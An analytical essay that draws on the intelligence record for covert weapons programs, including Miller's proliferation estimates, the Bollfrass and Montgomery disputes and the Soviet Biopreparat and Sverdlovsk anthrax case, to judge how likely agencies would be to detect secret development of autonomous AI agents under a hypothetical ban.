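# What the record of intelligence on covert weapons programs predicts about finding secret AI agent development

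## Intelligence estimates, covert programs and the question about AI agents

An intelligence estimate is an agency's written judgment about something it cannot observe directly, with a stated level of confidence. Some of the hardest estimates concern covert programs, which a state or organization hides because a rule forbids the work or because rivals would react. The best-documented examples are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs. Foreign agencies took many years to understand some of these programs and found others before those had produced a weapon. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British agencies also described weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

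A similar problem would arise if governments restricted AI. Some proposals would let developers build AI tools but not autonomous general agents, which are systems that pursue goals across many kinds of work with little human direction. Someone would then have to find developers who secretly broke the rule. No agency has done this, because no such rule exists. The record on weapons programs is the nearest substitute, and it offers some evidence of how likely agencies would be to find a violator, how late they would be, and how often they would accuse innocent developers.

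### How an estimate is made

The work begins with collection. On a suspected weapons program an agency draws mainly on human sources, intercepts, imagery and procurement data.

Human sources are spies, defectors and insiders who pass on what they know. A scientist who worked inside a laboratory can explain what the laboratory is for, which no photograph will show. The same scientist may also exaggerate, want asylum, or know only one corridor of the building. Intercepts are communications that an agency picks up in secret, such as telephone calls, emails and radio traffic. They can reveal who works with whom and who gives the orders, but careful people encrypt their messages or avoid sending them. Imagery, mostly from satellites, gives location and size. An analyst can measure a building, watch a fence go up and count the trucks, and the roof hides the rest. (Arms control treaties have a name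 for the satellites and other remote collection that a state runs by itself: national technical means.)

Procurement data are evidence of purchases, such as export licenses, shipping records and bank transfers. They can point to a program early because few states make all their own equipment. But much of this equipment is dual-use, meaning it is equally usable for permitted and forbidden purposes. For example, a fermenter can be used to produce vaccines or anthrax.

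Analysts then combine the intelligence, which other people have usually collected. To protect a human source, the collectors may give the analyst only a short description of that person. The analyst has to judge whether the source could have known what the report contains, and whether two reports that agree come from two people or from one person who talked twice.

The next step is to compare explanations. Suppose satellite images show a new fenced building near a provincial town, and customs records show a shipment of fermenters to a nearby firm. A weapons plant would explain both facts, but so would a vaccine plant whose owners worry about theft. Evidence that fits both explanations equally well should not change the analyst's opinion, however alarming it looks. Evidence that only one explanation predicts, such as a payroll that runs through the defense ministry, would help more. An agency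 that sees no sign of a program faces the same problem, because the country may not have one or may hide it well.

An estimate has to convey how sure the agency is, and US agencies do this with separate statements of likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the chance that the judgment is true. The agencies' written standards define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent. Confidence, graded high, moderate or low, describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. One can be high when the other is not. Someone who has examined a fair coin has high confidence that the chance of heads is one half, while an analyst who judges that a program is likely from a single untested defector's account may have only low confidence in that judgment.

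The numbers are needed because people can agree on a phrase and mean different odds by it. In 1951 US agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA official who had worked on the text, later asked colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20 percent to 80 percent.

Agencies also disagree with each other, and a good estimate shows it. An agency that rejects a judgment can put its own view in a footnote or a separate passage. Anyone who later checks the record can then see whether any agency had the right answer at the time, and which one. The alternative is compromise wording vague enough for everyone to sign, which hides the disagreement from the reader.

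The most formal American intelligence product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint written judgment by the US intelligence agencies. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who work for the Director of National Intelligence, manages the drafting. The council first settles the exact questions the estimate must answer. An analyst then writes a draft, agency representatives go through it together, often line by line, and the agency heads meet to approve the result. The main conclusions appear at the front as "key judgments", which are the only pages many readers look at. An NIE does not recommend a policy. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee is a comparable body.

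An NIE is useful to a forecaster because it is a dated record of what the agencies jointly believed, including their doubts. People who later gain access to the sites or the archives can compare it with what was there. An official's memory of having suspected something all along is much weaker evidence.

### Inspectors and intelligence agencies

International inspectors do a different job from intelligence agencies. The difference matters for AI because many proposals for checking an AI agreement resemble inspection.

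Nearly all states have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the verification process. Each state declares the amount and location of all nuclear material on its territory. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then visit the declared facilities, where they measure material, compare the plant's layout with the plans and maintain surveillance. These checks, called safeguards, are meant to prevent anyone from diverting declared material to weapons.

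This routine misses undeclared sites, which are facilities that a state should have reported but did not. Inspectors cannot measure material in a building they don't know about, and the IAEA has no spies. According to Baker, it depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and its own analysis of limited information. An agency may withhold a tip to protect the person who supplied the information. Once the IAEA has identified a suspect site, it can investigate, and it does so much more often in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that makes such visits politically easier. Inspectors therefore usually need intelligence about a hidden facility before they can inspect it.

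Baker finds that the older safeguards system, which negotiators had designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In every case, though, somebody discovered the weapons program or the state abandoned it before it had a bomb. The newer system with Additional Protocols has no known major failure. That is encouraging, but Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violation under the strongest systems, and the count excludes any violations that nobody has found.

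Several of the treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear arms did not rely on inspectors. The two sides monitored each other's deployed weapons with satellites, and presumably with spies. Missile silos and bomber bases are large, and each side already knew that the other had them. A program whose existence is secret is harder to detect.

### The question about AI agents

A tool system is an AI system that does bounded tasks on request and does not pursue goals of its own. Examples are programs that translate contracts or predict the shapes of proteins. An autonomous agent pursues goals over many steps with little human direction. An agent told to cut a company's costs might read the accounts, write software, negotiate with suppliers by email and change its plan when a supplier refuses. A general agent can do this across many fields.

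Both kinds of system run on the same chips, and developers can build both from the same language model, so almost everything needed to build an agent is what weapons-control specialists call dual-use. A model that answers one question at a time becomes a simple agent when a developer runs it in a loop, feeds the result of each step back to it and connects it to other software. The two kinds of system differ in their training, surrounding code and use, none of which is visible from outside a data center.

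Suppose a rule allows tool systems but forbids the development of autonomous general agents, and a state or company bound by the rule builds one in secret. Would intelligence agencies identify the work as agent development, and would they do so early enough for other governments to respond before the agent was working? An agency could identify the work correctly but too late. It could also learn that a secret AI project existed without ever establishing whether the product was an agent or a permitted tool.

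The difficulty of finding secret AI development depends heavily on who the violator is. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) considers three kinds: a state running a secret project with good security and perhaps hidden data centers; an established, generally law-abiding AI company already known to the authorities; and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. The authorities at least know where to look for the company. The weapons record covers states almost entirely, so it applies most directly to the secret state project and offers little evidence about the academics.

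The rule is hypothetical. As of December 2026, agents are legal, companies sell them widely, and there is no public sign that any state has adopted a rule separating them from tools. Published drafts of stricter agreements tend to base their limits on other distinctions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in capping the size of AI training runs and restricting dangerous research, while keeping today's safe applications available.

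Talks between those two countries are far from such an agreement. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents among the results of Xi Jinping's state visit in September. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned afterwards against any "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side had explained how this would work when Udinmwen reported on it in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep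 humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

### Why people look to weapons programs

Researchers who ask whether governments could police an AI agreement have few precedents to study. Baker chose nuclear arms control mainly because it offers more than fifty years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements with verification requirements. Baker also sees similarities between the two fields: rules would have to bind companies as well as governments, inspectors would have to work around commercial and state secrets, potential cheats have ample resources, and someone has to track dual-use items across a whole country. But states have so far treated AI's security risks as a fairly low priority and would probably tolerate less intrusion than they do for nuclear weapons.

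Baker is cautiously hopeful that enough preparation would reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty to a level that states have managed before. But this conclusion applies to AI development on thousands of specialized chips, and it assumes that inspectors can get access to the hardware.

The most recent work on the US-China case also leans toward checking what a party puts forward. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on lessons from past cooperation and ask how goals for AI governance can become concrete claims that another country could check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and stress that the available mechanisms vary in maturity. These approaches could help a great deal when both governments want to show they are complying. They help less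 with the claim "we have no secret program", because a government that has one will also deny it.

Scher comes closest to addressing the question about hidden agents. The paper lists 28 possible ways to verify restrictions on AI research, eight of them aimed at covert projects. Scher informally ranks whistleblowers first, then intelligence gathering on organizations that already look risky, then intelligence gathering on organizations that nobody has yet identified. To find the unidentified ones, Scher suggests that agencies work out who would be likely to do forbidden research and then use methods like those once used against covert weapons programs, including human sources and intercepts. Scher adds that AI research looks harder to detect than those programs because it leaves so little physical trace.

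The suggestion is reasonable, but its value depends on how well those methods worked. Scher cites the 2004 report of a committee of British Privy Counsellors, which examined the intelligence failure over Iraq as well as successes such as Libya. Both the failure and the successes are evidence of how well the same methods might find secret AI projects.

A forecast therefore has to start with a definition of a correct estimate and a fair way of counting cases. The next step is to ask the same questions about five cases: the Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat, Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, Iraq again in 2002, Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, and Libya. These give a rough base rate, which is how often something happens in a set of comparable cases. The step after that is to decide which lessons from weapons programs also apply to AI and test them against what outsiders have learned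 about AI development so far. Only then can a forecast estimate how likely detection is and how long it would take, with a range wide enough to reflect how few cases there are.

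## Deciding what counts as a correct estimate, and counting the record

An agency can be right that a weapons program exists but wrong about nearly everything a government would need to know to stop it. It can also describe a factory accurately, down to the number of fermenters, but misjudge its purpose. Robert Jervis cautions in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the concept of an intelligence failure is itself ambiguous. A fair comparison therefore has to ask the same questions about every case and score each answer separately.

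### The score sheet

The scorer grades each estimate on five points: the covert program's existence, purpose, scale, sites and progress toward a working weapon. For each one, the scorer compares what an agency wrote at a particular date with what inspectors, archives or the state's own admissions later showed. A judgment that something is "likely" counts as a yes. Silence about a real program counts as a miss, because a government cannot act on a warning it never received.

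The sheet has two more entries. The decisive source is the evidence that settled the agency's judgment, such as a defector's account. The detection lag is the time from the start of the covert program until an agency identified it for what it was.

In an invented case, a government begins making nerve agent inside a pesticide factory in 2001 and opens a second, larger plant at an army depot in 2004. A chemist from the pesticide factory defects in 2006, and a foreign agency writes an estimate based on the chemist's account. Inspectors enter the country in 2010 and find the records.

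| Line | The agency's judgment in 2006 | What the records showed | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is a covert program | There was | Right |
| Purpose | Chemical weapons for the army | The same | Right |
| Scale | About 20 tons a year | About 100 tons a year | Wrong |
| Sites | The pesticide works | The pesticide works and the depot | Partly right |
| Progress | Filled shells by about 2009 | Filled shells since 2005 | Wrong |

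The decisive source is the chemist, and the lag is five years. A government that bombed the pesticide works because of the estimate would leave most of the production running and face an army that already had the weapon. Most people would still call this a success, because the agency exposed a secret program.

The lag between a program's start and its discovery is hard to measure because few programs have a single starting date. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* quotes the historians Avner Cohen and Bill Burr on how the United States discovered Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona in the last months of 1960. By then, more than five years had passed since Israel secretly committed itself to a program that would give it the option of a bomb, more than three since its secret bargain with France, and at least two since the digging began. Counting from the digging is a fairer test of satellites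 and aircraft, which cannot photograph a decision, but the lag from the original commitment matters more to anyone enforcing a rule against the whole effort. Cohen and Burr think that discovery one or two years earlier might have ended the project, because Washington could have pressured the French and Norwegian suppliers.

A lag is also hard to judge without knowing how much time the program needed. In September 1962, American agencies gave the impression that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba. They were wrong, but they found the missiles in October, before they could be fired, and President Kennedy had time to respond.

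### Predicting who would want a bomb

The most careful count of American estimates covers which countries would try to get nuclear weapons, a question that comes before detection. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2021) compares the judgments that US agencies made between 1957 and 1966 with what the countries went on to do. The National Security Archive (2005), a research group in Washington that gets government documents declassified, published the first ten years of National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) on the subject.

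The estimates contained 253 judgments about foreign governments' nuclear intentions. Miller excluded 54 that used words such as "could" or "might", because no outcome can contradict them, which left 199. A judgment counted as correct if the agencies gave an event better than even odds and it happened within the stated period, normally ten years, or if they gave it worse than even odds and it did not happen. Close to 80 percent were correct. When Miller used another scholar's list of which countries had sought the bomb and when, the figure was 75 percent.

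The agencies' accuracy rose sharply between 1958 and 1960, which the average does not show. They were right 39 percent of the time in 1957, 56 percent in 1958 and 92 percent in 1960, and they stayed above 80 percent in the following estimates. Their confidence also became more reliable. In the two early estimates they treated 14 events as certain, and six of those happened. In the 1960s they treated 31 events as certain and were right 29 times.

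In the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, Miller gives separate percentages for predictions that a country would go after nuclear weapons and predictions that it would hold back. Turned back into whole numbers, they look like this:

| Estimates | Predicted pursuit, correctly | Predicted pursuit, wrongly | Predicted restraint, correctly | Predicted restraint, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
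| 1957–58 | 14 | 18 | 7 | 4 |
| 1960–66 | 43 | 8 | 92 | 13 |

These numbers also give something closer to a detection rate. When a country did pursue weapons, the agencies had predicted it in 14 of 18 early judgments (78 percent) and 43 of 56 later ones (77 percent). When a country held back, they had wrongly predicted pursuit in 18 of 25 early judgments (72 percent) but only 8 of 100 later ones (8 percent). So the agencies got no better at recognizing countries that wanted a bomb, but they wrongly suspected other countries far less often. Miller's regressions, which adjust for factors such as alliances and type of government, show the same pattern, with the false positive rate falling by 38 percentage points and the false negative rate by about one.

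The 77 percent is a share of judgments rather than of programs, and the same countries appear repeatedly. India and China alone account for 33 of the testable judgments.

Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. In the 1950s they had wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to seven countries at least twice each: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. In 1960 the CIA reviewed the accuracy of its 1958 estimate, and the estimates that followed were more accurate on all seven countries.

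Much of the case for learning rests on ruling out other explanations. The estimates had already improved in 1960, before Kennedy took office, so the change came too early to reflect his and Johnson's greater concern about proliferation compared with Eisenhower's. The first important treaty, a partial ban on nuclear tests, came in 1963. The board that supervised the estimates lost five of its 13 members between 1957 and 1958, but none of the remaining eight left before the jump in 1960. The first American spy satellites arrived at about the right time, but they photographed nuclear sites in countries such as China, India and Israel, while the estimates improved on Japan and Western Europe. Vaguer language does not explain the improvement either, because the share of untestable judgments was slightly higher in the 1950s.

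The appendix suggests a narrower lesson, since accuracy rose by about 70 percentage points for countries that the agencies had singled out as intelligence targets in 1958, but by 14 for the others, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Learning or extra effort could explain this pattern equally well. The better performance did last. Miller found that 89 percent of the judgments in a 1974 estimate were correct, even though most states had by then signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and cheats had more reason to hide.

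### Judging how far a program had got

In *Misunderestimation*, a 2006 conference paper whose journal version appeared in 2014, Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount assessed how well American agencies judged the progress of states trying to build nuclear weapons. They examined 16 of the 25 states that researchers believe tried, and found that the United States had overestimated these programs much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that Montgomery later counted nine overestimates among the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. In both versions, Montgomery and Mount attribute the errors mainly to policy. In the early 2000s, for example, American warnings about North Korea became more ominous as relations worsened.

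Alex Bollfrass, writing for the political science site Good Authority, comes to almost the opposite conclusion. Bollfrass used government archives to compare how American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while the German estimates were wrong half the time. When agencies were wrong, they usually underestimated how advanced a program was, and since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. Bollfrass treats the exaggerated claims about Iraq in 2003 as a major exception.

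Montgomery finds mostly overestimates and Bollfrass finds almost none, partly because they count different things. Montgomery gives each country a single verdict, so one prominent exaggeration can decide how a country scores. Bollfrass reports a share of estimates, so many unremarkable correct ones can outweigh a few bad ones. The periods also differ, since Montgomery's cases run from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s.

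They also disagree about particular countries. Montgomery counted North Korea as an overestimate in 2010, partly because the evidence for a developed uranium enrichment program seemed thin. That November, the North Koreans showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a hall full of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Bollfrass lists North Korea among the countries whose abilities US agencies underestimated. In WRAL's later *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea’s Nuclear Strides*, the complaint was that the agencies had foreseen the program but misjudged its timing. H. R. McMaster, then the national security adviser, admitted that progress had been quicker than most people believed. On the score sheet, the agencies were right about the program's existence and wrong about its progress. The North Korean case also shows that the verdict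 on an estimate of a secret program can change for years after the estimate is made.

Bollfrass found some patterns that are more useful to a forecaster than the overall score. Agencies did worse on large and complex programs, and collecting more information did not seem to compensate. They also did worse on programs that relied on imports, although one would expect foreign purchases to leave a trail. They did better where the IAEA's inspection rules were stricter, because even inspectors who only check the records of declared facilities make secret work harder to hide. Formal diplomatic commitments also helped, because analysts inferred from the restrictions a government refused to accept which options it wanted to keep.

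### The pull toward overprediction

American officials expected too many countries to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara gave President Kennedy a secret study naming eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had it by then, though India tested a device a year later.

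Analysts overpredicted mainly because they concentrated on what countries were able to build, which is easier to observe than what their leaders want. Ability is a poor guide to whether a country will build nuclear weapons. Of the 31 countries that had at least one plant able to enrich uranium or separate plutonium between 1939 and 2012, only ten went on to build a nuclear arsenal.

Individuals lean the same way. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected over 60,000 judgments by nearly 1,900 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most survey questions concerned facts that Friedman could check at once, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements that participants gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave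 a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Participants were overconfident in both directions, but more so when they believed a statement than when they doubted it.

The wording of the questions might have caused that difference, so Friedman ran an experiment. Some participants estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 such pairs, the average total was 110 percent, and 244 pairs totaled more than 100. People apparently find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. An analyst judging whether a factory makes weapons therefore starts out slightly biased toward yes. Friedman recommends having analysts weigh several explanations at once.

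These were quick survey answers, whereas an NIE takes many people weeks or months. Friedman summarizes studies of finished intelligence, whose results are more mixed. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts of the Middle East and found the analysts too cautious. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found 99 American forecasts overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. Review by colleagues may cancel the bias, or a nervous institution may overcorrect it. Friedman also found that participants who spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been gave more cautious and more accurate answers.

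### Why a high score need not mean good detection

Miller measured how well agencies judged governments' intentions, so none of these percentages is the chance that an agency will find a hidden site. An analyst can often judge intentions from politics, without knowing where any facility is. By 1960, for example, the estimates on West Germany rested on its doubts about American protection, its fear of the Soviet reaction and opposition at home.

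About 82 percent of the testable judgments on Israel in Miller's data were correct, slightly better than the average for all countries. Yet the United States took years to notice the construction site at Dimona, and a government committee reviewed the failure in January 1961. Other services stayed uncertain for much longer. According to the Wilson Center, West Germany's foreign intelligence service told the chancellor in 1974 that Israel would have had enough plutonium for four or five bombs, but in 1985 it still had no proof that Israel had built any.

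The main difficulty in finding hidden stocks of weapons is knowing where to look, according to the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of nuclear weapons, and simple shielding hides the radiation. The Academies judged that satellites and other remote collection were unlikely to find such a store, and that human sources were the surest way to find one. A store is an extreme case because it needs few staff and little traffic, so it is harder to detect than a factory. But it shows how far success at detection can fall below the scores for predicting intentions.

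Easy questions are another reason for high scores. Suppose an agency watches 100 AI companies and four of them are secretly breaking a rule. If the agency clears all 100, it is right 96 percent of the time but finds none of the four. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Abbot Smith, a CIA official who helped produce the estimates, tried to work out how often they were right and gave up. By about 1969 the agencies had written 1,200 to 1,500 of them, containing at least 25,000 judgments. Smith guessed that the vast majority were correct, but thought that even a score of 95 percent would be nothing to be proud of, because most of the judgments were too easy.

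This objection weakens Miller's result only slightly. The data include 21 judgments on countries that hardly anyone suspected, such as Norway, Portugal, Denmark and the smaller communist states of Eastern Europe, and the agencies got every one right. Without these judgments, the score drops only to about 76 or 77 percent. The objection is stronger against Bollfrass's figure of well over 90 percent, since we would expect a score that high if most estimates covered programs that nobody disputed. But the continental agencies got half of their estimates wrong, so the questions can't all have been easy.

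Miller was right to exclude the 54 judgments that were too vague to test, but an official who reads that a country "might" want a bomb has not been usefully warned. If those judgments count as failures to give an answer, the agencies were both clear and correct in 156 of 253 cases, or 62 percent.

Smith's own defense of the record shows how much the score depends on whether one is judging estimates of existence or of progress. A senator had accused the agencies of repeatedly underrating the Soviet Union. Smith replied that in fifteen or twenty years no important new Soviet weapons system had appeared without advance notice in an NIE. The dates were often wrong, usually because the agencies had expected the weapon too early. That record is excellent on existence and mediocre on progress. The United States was also watching the Soviet Union more closely than any other country, so one would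 not expect agencies to do as well against a violator they had never heard of.

### Cases that never reach the record

People learn about intelligence from famous cases, and most are famous because something went wrong. Bollfrass points out that legislative inquiries and news investigations expose failures and tell the public little about ordinary competence. Smith saw the same thing inside government, where senior readers would judge the whole output by the two or three estimates that had mattered to them. A collection of famous cases will therefore tend to make the detection rate look too low and false alarms look too common. Syria's reactor and Libya's centrifuges are exceptions, because they became famous when agencies found them. Biopreparat, Iraq twice, Syria and Libya are useful cases for studying how agencies succeed and fail. But two finds in five cases do not establish a detection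 rate of 40 percent, because a different choice of cases would have given a different number.

Programs that nobody ever found bias the record in the opposite direction. They are missing from every dataset, so the measured detection rate is too high. Some known programs nearly stayed out of the historical record, or could have been documented far less fully. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, dismantled them and told the world in March 1993. The National Academies describe how the IAEA then used the enrichment plant's daily records to reconstruct its output, to within about 5 percent of the declared stock, and found no evidence that anything was missing. Much of what historians know about the program comes from files the government chose to open.

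Nobody knows how many programs were never discovered, but even a few could noticeably lower the detection rate. If agencies had detected 12 of 16 known programs, the rate would be 75 percent. Four undiscovered programs would reduce it to 60 percent. For nuclear weapons, the number of undiscovered programs is probably small, because the factories are large and states that finish a bomb tend to test it or hint at it. Small projects that a government gave up early are easier to miss. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) gives a reason to think the number may be growing. It uses the history of centrifuges in twenty countries to argue that nearly any state could now build a basic one without foreign help, and that a secret centrifuge program is enormously difficult to detect.

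Some successes may also stay secret. An agency may find a program early, its government may complain in private, and the other state may quietly stop. Leaving out such cases makes the estimated detection rate too low. It also makes the typical lag before detection too long, since programs in their first year are the easiest to end without publicity. No outsider knows how often this has happened. The Wilson Center found that British records on Israel's program become hard to trace after 1973 and that officials have blacked out several titles in a register of reports. But censors will hide a failure as readily as a success, so the blacked-out titles are weak evidence of secret successes.

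A successful warning can even count as an error. Smith imagined that an estimate correctly gives an event a 60 percent chance, and that the United States acts on it and prevents the event. Anyone who later compares the prediction with the outcome will mark it wrong. Some "false alarms" in a count of predictions may be successful warnings like this, which would make the agencies look more alarmist than they were.

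Other false alarms leave no trace. The mistake over Iraq became known because an invasion let investigators search the country. When an agency wrongly suspects a factory and later loses interest, nobody publishes a correction, and the owners may never learn that they were under suspicion. The recorded number of false alarms is therefore too low. The officials in Friedman's survey tended to believe the claim in front of them, which is some reason to think that unrecorded false alarms are not rare. Miller avoided part of the problem by scoring every testable judgment in a series of estimates, including those on countries where nothing happened. No comparable public series exists for hidden sites, so evidence about finding them has to come from individual cases.

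## Reading a miss: the Soviet Biopreparat program

In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons program in history, in violation of a treaty it had signed. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that also made medicines and veterinary products. American agencies suspected a violation for years, and in 1985 they described part of the arrangement in a secret memorandum. They missed less than some writers imply by calling the West's failure to discover the program the greatest intelligence failure of the Cold War.

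### A weapons program inside a civilian industry

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force since March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain had proposed it after the United States gave up its own biological weapons program in 1969. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the British draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspection, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

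The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the effort had stalled. One reason was that Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose rejection of genetics had set Soviet biology back a generation. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how a well-connected biochemist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, found a way to catch up. He apparently cared more about getting money for biology than about weapons, but he knew Soviet leaders would pay for a weapon far more readily than for a drug. In 1971 the leadership issued a top-secret edict for a new program based on genetic engineering.

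The Soviet Union created Biopreparat in 1973 or 1974. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, dates the founding decree to 1973, while Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, writes that the Politburo formed and funded the organization over 1973 and 1974. It officially belonged to civilian industry, but a directorate of the Ministry of Defense funded it, supervised it and supplied most of its staff. Many of its plants sold real products at home and abroad. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, so the secret weapons program could expand under cover of real civilian growth.

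Davis's and Smithson's estimates of the Soviet program both total about 65,000 people, but they divide the people differently. Davis counts 52 Biopreparat sites with at least 50,000 staff, plus about 15,000 people in the Ministry of Defense's own facilities. Smithson counts just under 40 Biopreparat facilities, where about 30,000 people worked on weapons, and 40 to 50 facilities in the whole program, including institutes under the health and agriculture ministries. Davis includes garages, workshops and cover operations, which may explain the higher number of sites. The totals may agree only because both rest on the accounts of the same few insiders.

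The program worked on anthrax, plague, tularemia, smallpox and Marburg virus, among others. Leitenberg reports that by 1990 it had tested 13 disease agents along with the means to deliver them. At least seven or eight factories were kept ready for war, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. But the weapons in stock still contained no genetically modified strains.

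Historians know much less about how the Soviet Union meant to use its biological weapons. Davis writes that missiles carrying plague were available before 1985, but Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. Carus (2014), reviewing Leitenberg and Zilinskas's standard history, notes that the book can describe only two weapons, a small bomb and an aircraft sprayer, which seems very little for so large a program. Most of the evidence comes from Biopreparat scientists, who were not cleared to see war plans, and the military archives remain closed.

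### From a suspicious compound to an accusation

Western governments paid little attention to biological weapons after 1972. Davis, who worked on the subject in British defense intelligence, recalls that agencies closed desks, cut budgets and let experienced people retire. They still watched some military sites. According to Paperless Archives' *Soviet Biological Weapons Sverdlovsk 1979 Accident*, a commercial collection of declassified files, American analysts in the 1970s noticed tall incinerator stacks, cold stores, animal pens and double barbed-wire fences at an institute in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. A closed institute making vaccines against dangerous diseases might have had all of these.

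In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. The first public report appeared that October, in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet emigrants. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that in a report of October 15, CIA analysts noted rumors of 40 to 60 deaths and a suspect installation in the city, but found too little evidence to connect the two. As more reports came in, American agencies went back to satellite images and intercepts from the spring, collected about six months before anyone knew what to look for in them. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defense minister.

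By March 1980 an interagency committee on weapons had reviewed the evidence in *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, which the State Department has since published. The committee concluded that the outbreak came from an accident at the military facility, which the agencies had long suspected of weapons research. It also found a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active program there. It argued from the number of deaths, which seemed to require more anthrax than any peaceful purpose would. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but dissented in part, because it saw no adequate evidence that the facility was still producing them.

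A working group of the same committee stated the finding less firmly. According to a memorandum of October 1981, the group thought it highly probable that the Soviets still had some anthrax for weapons, but only "possible" that the program at Sverdlovsk was active.

### The dispute over the anthrax

Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. This was somewhat plausible, because anthrax was common among livestock in the region and veterinarians had reported animal deaths before doctors reported any human ones. American analysts thought spores had escaped into the air and killed people who breathed them in. Because the deaths continued for nearly two months, the analysts thought other people had died from eating meat from cattle infected by the same cloud.

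The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence. Meselson doubted the American account because it implied cases of intestinal anthrax, for which he saw no evidence, and relied mostly on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that even a real leak might have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present autopsy data in the United States, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

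The Soviet government kept foreign investigators out of Sverdlovsk, so Meselson couldn't lead a team there until after the country had collapsed. The team visited in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Local doctors had kept tissue slides from the victims, and the slides showed damage between the lungs that is characteristic of inhaled anthrax. The team also interviewed survivors and families and mapped where each victim had lived and worked.

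*The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Meselson and colleagues, reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would have sickened people wherever it was sold, so it probably would not have concentrated cases in a strip downwind of the facility. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* gave the death toll as 68.

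The study settled where the anthrax came from and showed that the agencies had been right about the leak, though they had probably been wrong about the second stage. Researchers had since rediscovered experiments from the 1950s showing that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms, so a single cloud could explain deaths over two months.

The study did not settle how much anthrax had escaped. Meselson estimated between a few milligrams and a gram. American defense analysts had put it at up to 10 kilograms, at least ten thousand times as much, and veterans of the old American program laughed at the lower figure. The amount matters because the committee had inferred an illegal program from it in 1980. If Meselson is right, the committee's main argument was wrong, even though its conclusion was correct. The case for a weapons plant now rests on the accounts of people who worked in the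 program. They said that the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale and that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter.
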